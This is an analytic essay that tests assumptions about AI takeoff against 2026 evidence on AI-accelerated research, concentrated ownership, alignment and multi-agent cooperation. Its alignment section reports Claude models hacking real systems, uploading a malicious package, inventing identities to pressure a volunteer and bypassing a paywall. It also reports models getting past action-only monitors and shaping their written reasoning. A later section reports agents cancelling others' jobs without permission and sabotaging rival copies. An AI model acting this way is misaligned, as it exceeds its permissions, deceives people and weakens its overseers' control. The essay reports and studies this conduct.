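| **Number of actors** | Many people, firms and states have comparable AI | One company or state pulls away from the rest |
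| **Alignment** | Most AI does what its owner wants, and owners can correct mistakes as they appear | The leader's AI must be aligned before it becomes too powerful to correct, and its owner's aims matter enormously |
| **Time to correct errors** | Years, so reforms and treaties have a chance | Weeks or months, so most safeguards must exist beforehand |
| **Who solves shared problems** | Governments, voters and coalitions, if they can agree | The leader, if it wants to |

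## Whether the three assumptions fit the facts so far

How much time people will have depends partly on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. In the autumn of 2026, METR, Anthropic and Google each published evidence on this, and their answers seem to conflict.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and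 October 2025, but they were quite uncertain and thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the calculation includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4.

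The result also depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a steady rate with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

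Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, when developers were beginning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. It had been more cautious in its own public statements, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and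 considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

### What it means for Claude to lead the work

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the method, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

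By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it alone. Because Claude rated its own company's use of Claude, these figures could be wrong in ways a human reviewer would notice.

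This figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa makes a similar point about programming. If half of a researcher's time goes on other things that AI can't speed up, even instant programming can at most double the researcher's output. AI that helps with nearly everything can increase output by more than this.

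In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, starts from the doubled pace and asks how much AI must be helping the researchers. She separates the progress that comes from more computing power from the progress that comes from better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, because computing power still supplies the same amount (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

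Better methods require both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much work. New ideas also keep getting harder to find. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times. Her calculation depends on a simple model, but it shows how AI could make researchers many times faster while only doubling the company's progress.

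### Google's steadier trend

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by contrast, found that AI had automated some parts of the company's research but found no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) adds that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

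Less than two months later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't say the process could run without people.

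Both of Google's statements could be true. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as it did a year ago, and AI lets the same team do twice as much work. Progress then continues at the old pace, but without AI the pace would have halved. Google may also be releasing models more often without improving them faster. Or something may have changed between October and late November, though a single interview isn't enough to establish that.

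| Measurement | What it compares | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR on Anthropic** | Growth in test scores now and before October 2025 | About twice as fast | One company, and most of the evidence is secret |
| **Anthropic on its own research** | Work led by Claude and work led by people | Claude led 26% in August 2026 | A share of the work doesn't measure speed |
| **Google on its own research** | The whole research process and its past trend | No significant acceleration | Google assessed itself |

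The companies may also differ because Anthropic actually gets more help from AI. Each company measures its progress against its own past, using its own index, so the figures don't show which is moving faster.

### A test that models passed in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Mowshowitz had reported in two blog posts that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around the model made a difference of nearly 30 points.

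A rise like this shows that models can learn to do something new within months, but not whether progress is accelerating. Scores on a single test often shoot up once models can do that kind of problem at all, and after that the test can't measure much further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

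The length of task that AI can complete has been tracked for longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to about eightfold. Task length here means the time a person would need, so it doesn't measure how much the work is worth.

On this evidence, AI development looks more like what Larsen calls a continuous takeoff than one that stays slow. But his continuous takeoff also ends in an explosion, which hasn't happened. AI has already changed how people do AI research, and that research seems to be speeding up, at least at one leading company. Narayanan and Kapoor said automated AI research was the development most likely to prove them wrong. The wider economy still fits their view, since it is growing far more slowly than in Christiano's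 slow takeoff.

The next year should help show whether the slow view or the fast one is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that time. Globaia adds that METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work. If Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by late 2027 and progress is still only about twice as fast as before October 2025, something other than researchers' work must be holding it back, and a slow takeoff will look more likely. If progress is four or five times as fast, and other companies see the same speedup, the fast view will look much stronger.

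### Many users and few owners

More than a billion people use AI, so access is already wide. Open models are only a few months behind the best American ones, so even a small firm or a poor country can have very capable AI. But if the leading models now improve twice as fast as before, a six-month lag means as large a gap in capability as a year's lag used to.

That lag excludes the models that companies keep to themselves. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford adds that AI companies run their models with very roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Even with the same model, a company could have it try thousands of approaches to a problem while a customer paid for one.

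Owning part of an AI company has become easier. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest such sale on record. People with savings can now receive some of the company's profits, but Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that these shareholders have almost no control over it. A trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

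Computing power is harder to share than a finished model. The amount used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A laboratory that could match the leaders today but bought no more chips would have about a twentieth of their computing power in two years. It could still download a model, but only if a company with enough chips was willing to give one away.

Outsiders know little about how the leading companies use their chips. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators verify such measurements.

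### Why AI may favour the head office

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, predicts that powerful AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. It starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A distant planner doesn't know what a shopkeeper knows, such as which customer likes peppermint ice cream.

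AI weakens this argument because it can turn much of what the shopkeeper knows into data that a head office can copy, and it can process far more of that data than human managers could. Managers at Walmart's headquarters can already see from checkout records what is selling in each shop.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a chain of cafés to show what still favours local ownership. A manager who owns her café can keep earning money if she falls out with the chain, so she has reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. She has less reason if the head office owns the café. But the head office can coordinate all the cafés, which may make everyone's effort worth more.

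In their model, λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value, before the gain from coordination, that a manager could realise without the head office. With N similar cafés, of which the head office can keep track of K, central ownership produces more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the head office can track only 50 of them, the condition holds when λ is more than about 2.4. If AI lets it track all 100, λ needs to be only a little above 1.2. Central ownership is always better when the condition holds, but it can also be better when it doesn't. The formula assumes that the managers' knowledge can be passed on. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model, which was also Hayek's view.

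Computers had this effect on some businesses long before today's AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies decided when each shop should mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half to a third. But big chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so this history only modestly supports a prediction about AI.

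Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that work against centralisation. People may still handle rare situations better than AI, which has little data on them. Competition law can stop a merger, and voters may insist on human judges. A signal from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some of its own decisions. AI could also give an independent café the know-how that only a chain used to have. They still expect the benefits of coordination to outweigh these forces where local decisions strongly affect each other. Much like Drago and Laine, they warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation and give people less reason to invest in skills.

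AI is therefore widely shared only in the sense that many people can use it, since they don't control it. This supports the worry about gradual disempowerment more than the hope that everyone will bargain as an equal. The world is still multipolar, but only a few companies and states have comparable power. Open models that matched the companies' best internal models for several years would be good evidence that power was spreading. If one company kept its best model private and its rivals fell more than a year behind, the prediction of a single leader would become more plausible.

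### Whether AI does what people want

In daily use, AI mostly does what people ask, since more than a billion people would hardly use it otherwise. Anthropic's monitoring gives some idea of how often its agents attempt something unacceptable. According to IT之家, an automatic system checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. That share is small, but it amounts to more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, and it includes only those the system flagged as dangerous.

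People see very little of this activity. Another automatic system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review roughly the 50 highest-priority ones. Anthropic therefore relies mostly on AI to supervise other AI.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

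The models had some excuse, since their instructions were wrong. A person who believed they were in a drill might also break into a computer, but a careful person would stop on noticing signs that it belonged to a real company. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted such signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

Bot Mutiny describes a more deceptive example from a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny also describes a case outside security testing. While working on a statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked to, in order to download vote counts from the state of Georgia.

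In the security tests and the statistics project, Claude was working on its assigned task but failed to respect limits that a decent employee would have understood without being told. The scenario assumes AI that reliably stays within those limits, so these incidents are evidence against that assumption, even though the models didn't turn against their owners.

People supervise many models by reading the reasoning they write down while they work. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

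The researchers asked for this behaviour, so the tests show what models can do rather than what they would do unprompted. But a company that can't see how its AI reached a decision will find it harder to notice when the AI starts ignoring its wishes. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace written reasoning. The monitoring systems also have ordinary flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the one OpenAI used for its internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

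Current AI is therefore aligned well enough to be very useful, but not reliably enough to meet the scenario's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned fits the evidence better than assuming that obedience is a solved problem. So does Critch's view that alignment is a matter of degree and needs regular checking. The incidents don't show that more capable models will behave worse, since companies also give newer models harder tasks and more freedom.

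The assumption of broad alignment would be better supported if independent evaluators with access to companies' internal records followed agents through a year of ordinary work and found no serious breaches. The evaluators would also need monitors that caught misbehaviour even when testers had told a model to hide it. If models began hiding their actions from their owners during ordinary work, the assumption would be much harder to defend.

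## Whether private gains add up to public ones

AI already does most of what its users ask, so researchers can check whether helping each user also helps everyone else. Studies of programmers, scientists and job applicants have found large gains for individuals but often much smaller gains for the group.

Private gains can fail to add up to public ones for three reasons. Faster work may pile up at a later step that is as slow as before. People may be competing for a fixed prize, such as a job, which one person can win only if another loses. Or widespread use of AI may destroy variety or information that others relied on.

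Contests for fixed prizes and losses of variety or information can be collective action problems, because each person's use of AI can leave the others worse off. A slow step in a process also holds things up, but whoever speeds it up gets the benefit, so it isn't a collective action problem.

### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

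| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| **Lines of code** | 17.3 times as much |
| **Commits (saved batches of changes)** | 2.8 times |
| **Pull requests (changes submitted for review)** | 2.5 times |
| **Projects worked on** | 1.5 times |
| **Releases (packaged versions for users)** | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that code and human work matter equally at a single stage:

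output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here c is the amount of code and h is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. If h stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by about 26%. Output can't double unless people do at least 59% more work, however much code there is.

At one software firm, output at the pull-request stage did double. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to produce twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers. Ten months after the request, the average active developer (among the 564 with at least three active months) was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes that the firm later had to undo didn't rise.

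He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. The firm was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending on the tools.

The company's pull requests tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half. It coped mostly by having AI review code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The steady rate of undone changes is reassuring, but it doesn't include mistakes that nobody has noticed.

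The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both find that pull requests more than doubled, but Demirer and colleagues also look at new apps and how much people use them, which He and colleagues don't. In three of the four app marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

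### More applicants for the same jobs

People also have limited time for apps, so a developer who gains users may be taking them from another. The same problem is more obvious among job applicants. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analysed about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. The average job drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. The share of jobs that led to a hire barely changed, so an application's chance of success fell by 55%.

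AI explains only part of the increase in applications. Most of the increase came from more people applying, and the average person sent only 23% more. But someone who responded by sending fewer would have fallen even further behind.

Competition for attention can still help the audience by giving it more to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, and that by 2025 more than half contained AI-written text. The average book had fewer readers, but they estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, by 7% in 2025.

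AI can also make a contest fairer. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared scientists who began using AI to write with similar scientists who didn't. Across three online collections of papers, the users' output rose by 36% to 60%. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% to 89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. The best journals have limited room, so some of these gains must come at other scientists' expense. But the gains go disproportionately to people who had been disadvantaged by having to write in a second language.

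### What a good application used to prove

Besides losing time, employers on Freelancer.com lost a way to judge applicants. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score how well each application was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Tailoring an application took effort, and people who made the effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After AI made tailored applications easy to write, employers gave them much less weight, and they no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish the job.

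Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. Employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, but the total loss is only about 1%, partly because workers save the time they used to spend writing and less able workers tend to have lower costs. These results are simulated, not observed, and the model assumes that employers find no substitute for the applications.

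Each applicant still has good reason to let AI write the application, even if all the able applicants would prefer that nobody did. Scientific journals have a similar problem. Kusumegi and colleagues found that when scientists wrote without AI, papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published. Among papers written with AI, the relationship reversed. If editors can't use careful writing as a clue to a paper's quality, they may rely more on the author's reputation, which would undo some of the gains for researchers working in a second language.

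### Ten laboratories with one adviser

Good advice can leave a group worse off if everyone follows it. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a cure, and each has a 20% chance of finding it with its own method. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now an AI recommends a method with a 30% chance of success, and all ten adopt it. Each laboratory has improved its own chances, but they all succeed or fail together, so the chance of a cure drops to 30%.

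(The numbers are invented.) Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers each year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure variety, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of this space than other batches, probably because scientists use AI where there is already plenty of data.

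This shows that papers that used AI are less varied than other papers, not that science as a whole has narrowed. They made up only 0.75% of the total, and a scientist who writes an extra paper on a popular topic hasn't necessarily abandoned an unpopular one. Most of the evidence also predates language models.

Experiments with writers show the conflict more directly. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI made individual stories more original but also more alike. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), people's work became less varied as more of them used the same AI agent. In a metaphor-writing experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), however, native speakers who used AI only for refinement got better ratings without making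 the whole collection less varied.

Rewards can change this. In two randomised trials reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), people rewarded for being more original than their peers produced more varied writing than people rewarded only for quality. Those rewarded for originality still used AI but copied less of its text word for word.

The laboratories would respond to rewards too. Suppose the laboratories that find the cure split a single prize. If all ten follow the AI, each expects on average 3% of the prize (a 30% chance of a tenth). A laboratory that goes back to its own method expects almost 15%, because it will probably be alone if it succeeds.

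People can also get more varied advice from AI. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) brought the variety of AI-generated product ideas almost up to the human level by combining models from several companies and giving them different personas or constraints. Generating many more ideas also helped.

### Where the group gained too

The best evidence that AI can widen a whole field comes from AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

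Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose shapes were unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes scientists already knew, for which the predictions added little. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of experimental work devoted to new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold2 appeared. Research on neglected human genes also ended up about 29% above its 2020 level, after adjusting for the earlier trend.

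Sun and colleagues argue that AI widens a field when it raises the chance of success most in the least understood areas. Suppose a scientist has a 50% chance of success with a familiar protein and a 10% chance with an unfamiliar one, and success with the unfamiliar one is worth three times as much. The familiar protein is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.5 against 0.3. If AI raises the chances to 60% and 30%, the unfamiliar protein becomes better, at 0.9 against 0.6. If AI instead raises them to 80% and 12%, the case for the familiar protein gets stronger, at 0.8 against 0.36.

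AlphaFold2's predictions were also a public good, but Hill and Stein found no increase so far in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins. Here too, a later step may be holding back the benefits, as scientists may first need to learn more about what these proteins do.

Language models may also be broadening scientists' interests. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, tracked 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which they published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend, and papers in the major fields spread more evenly across topics. Scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI use broadened the most. But they already had wider interests before 2022, so AI may not be the cause.

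Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little change in the variety of scientific papers. They measured how much randomly paired papers differed in a set of 2.5 million from five disciplines. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before, and computer science had been narrowing since well before ChatGPT. An apparent narrowing in the health and life sciences came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' roles. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' findings, because individual scientists can explore more fields while science as a whole covers the same ground. Together, the studies don't show that language models have made science narrower.

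In hiring, AI can give employers new information about applicants to replace what it has destroyed. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more offers and were 18% more likely to start work, and 30-day retention rose by 17%. The people hired were no less productive. The AI interviews were more consistent and drew out more relevant information.

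That is a gain for both the employers and the applicants they hired, though it doesn't show whether the extra hires took jobs that other people would have got. It also matters who was using the AI, because applicants want to look good, while employers want to judge them accurately.

### What carries over to transformative AI

Bottlenecks are the least reliable guide to a world with much more capable AI. So far, better tools haven't closed the gap between code written and software released. Automatic completion alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, while all the tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. But this bottleneck exists only because people still do some of the work. If AI could also review, test and release software, the bottleneck would disappear, and so would one reason to expect AI to spread slowly.

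People and states would still compete for fixed prizes, however capable AI becomes. Only one applicant can get a particular job, and two states can't both have the stronger missile defence. Growth can create more jobs or more readers, but it can't improve everyone's position relative to everyone else.

AI could reduce variety or increase it. If most people rely on a few companies' models, every laboratory and government could end up with the same blind spots. But one laboratory with enough computing power could have its AI try all ten methods in the example, which would restore the 89% chance of a cure. The laboratory would have to make a deliberate effort to do this or be rewarded for being different.

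The loss of information may be partly temporary. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models how scientists respond to AI under fixed rules of science, but expects institutions to change those rules eventually. The data on job applications and scientific writing end in mid-2024, before many employers or journals had adapted. Employers and journals would have time to find better tests in a takeoff lasting decades, but they might never catch up if AI learned to pass each new test within months.

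These studies also come from settings where someone can change the rules. An employer can replace cover letters with interviews, a website can limit applications, and a funder can pay for unusual research. No one has that power over rival states, so private gains may be harder to turn into public ones in arms control or climate policy than in hiring or science.

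## Whether AI agents help groups cooperate

The people in those studies mostly used AI on their own. Their individual gains might benefit the whole group more if their AI agents also negotiated with each other, for example to divide a budget or agree on a limit that everyone would keep. In early tests, groups of agents have often done worse than a single agent working for everyone.

Agents that work for different users may compete, since each tries to get what its own user wants. Agents with a common goal have no conflict of interest, but they can still misunderstand each other or leave a job for another agent to do. Krier's hope that agents will bargain on everyone's behalf concerns agents with separate users, so experiments on those agents are the most relevant to it. Experiments on agents with a common goal show what can go wrong even when their interests don't conflict.

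### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for a shared resource. In some, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of AI computing that is too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers try to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, or urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The study compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served all the users. It tested five Claude, GPT and Qwen models, usually with 20 runs of each set-up.

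The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the highest possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them was rebooked.

| What the users shared | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with a leader or extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
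| **Computing allowance** | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| **Software release** | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| **Clinic appointments** | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The agents often did nothing, and they seldom failed because they pushed too hard for their users. As the groups sharing a computing allowance grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In a fourth set of scenarios, groups ordered food or booked trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it had read it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 45.5%.

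Easy communication wasn't enough by itself. Without messages, Opus 5 teams got only 7% of the possible value from the computing allowance. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, teams for four of the five models did at least as well without messages as with them.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can have a high total score even when some users lost their work.

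The comparison's main weakness is that the coordinator received every user's full request, and all the scenarios allowed a sensible compromise. Rival firms might refuse to tell one AI so much. The researchers also chose remedies specific to each setting after studying what had gone wrong.

### A reserve that agents emptied

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested agents that couldn't communicate. In each run, four copies of the same model managed separate electricity supplies, with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each had instructions to keep its own supply going, and all four could draw on a shared reserve but couldn't see what the others took. The experiment used small GPT, Gemini and Grok models in 180 runs of 24 rounds each.

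Each day the reserve refilled by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed of refilling. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, and gains nothing when it is empty. In the harsher of the two main shortage conditions, K was 60 kilowatt-hours and r was 0.611, so it could regain at most about 9.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The four agents together needed 11. If each had done without about half a kilowatt-hour out of its nightly 10, they could have kept the reserve going, ignoring wear on the storage. In 29 of 30 runs they emptied it instead.

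The same agents preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. The researchers also calculated that selfish users who cared enough about later rounds would preserve it even in a shortage, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The agents behaved as though the future mattered too little, but the experiment can't show whether they planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve refills. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably but didn't help GPT or Grok.

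Larger models might do better, and real users could talk, keep records and punish overuse. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities have preserved shared resources through monitoring and graduated penalties. The experiment therefore shows what may happen without such agreements, but it doesn't test whether agents could make them.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

A compromise is harder to find when only one user can get what they asked for. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled accounts, shut down competing programs and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

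Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is encouraging, though Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. Copies of one model may also reach a truce more easily than agents from rival companies would.

### Agents with a common goal

Agents can neglect a problem even when none of them gains by it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI teams of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

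The teams had to decide how much money to spend on saving lives, because no program could treat most of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and sending everyone else home would cost $1,445 per patient on average. A program that stayed within the budget could treat no more than 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

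Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of the cases 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's ability therefore didn't predict how safely it would work in a team. Each set-up had about 30 runs, and all the models were versions of Claude.

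The researchers blame diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams finished their own parts, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program or repair the failures they found. These differences accounted for about 84% of the gap in the sepsis task and a smaller share in the recommender task.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of it. This worked because the agents had no reason to refuse the job. A country that saves money by leaving emission cuts to others has a reason to refuse, so naming a lead wouldn't be enough.

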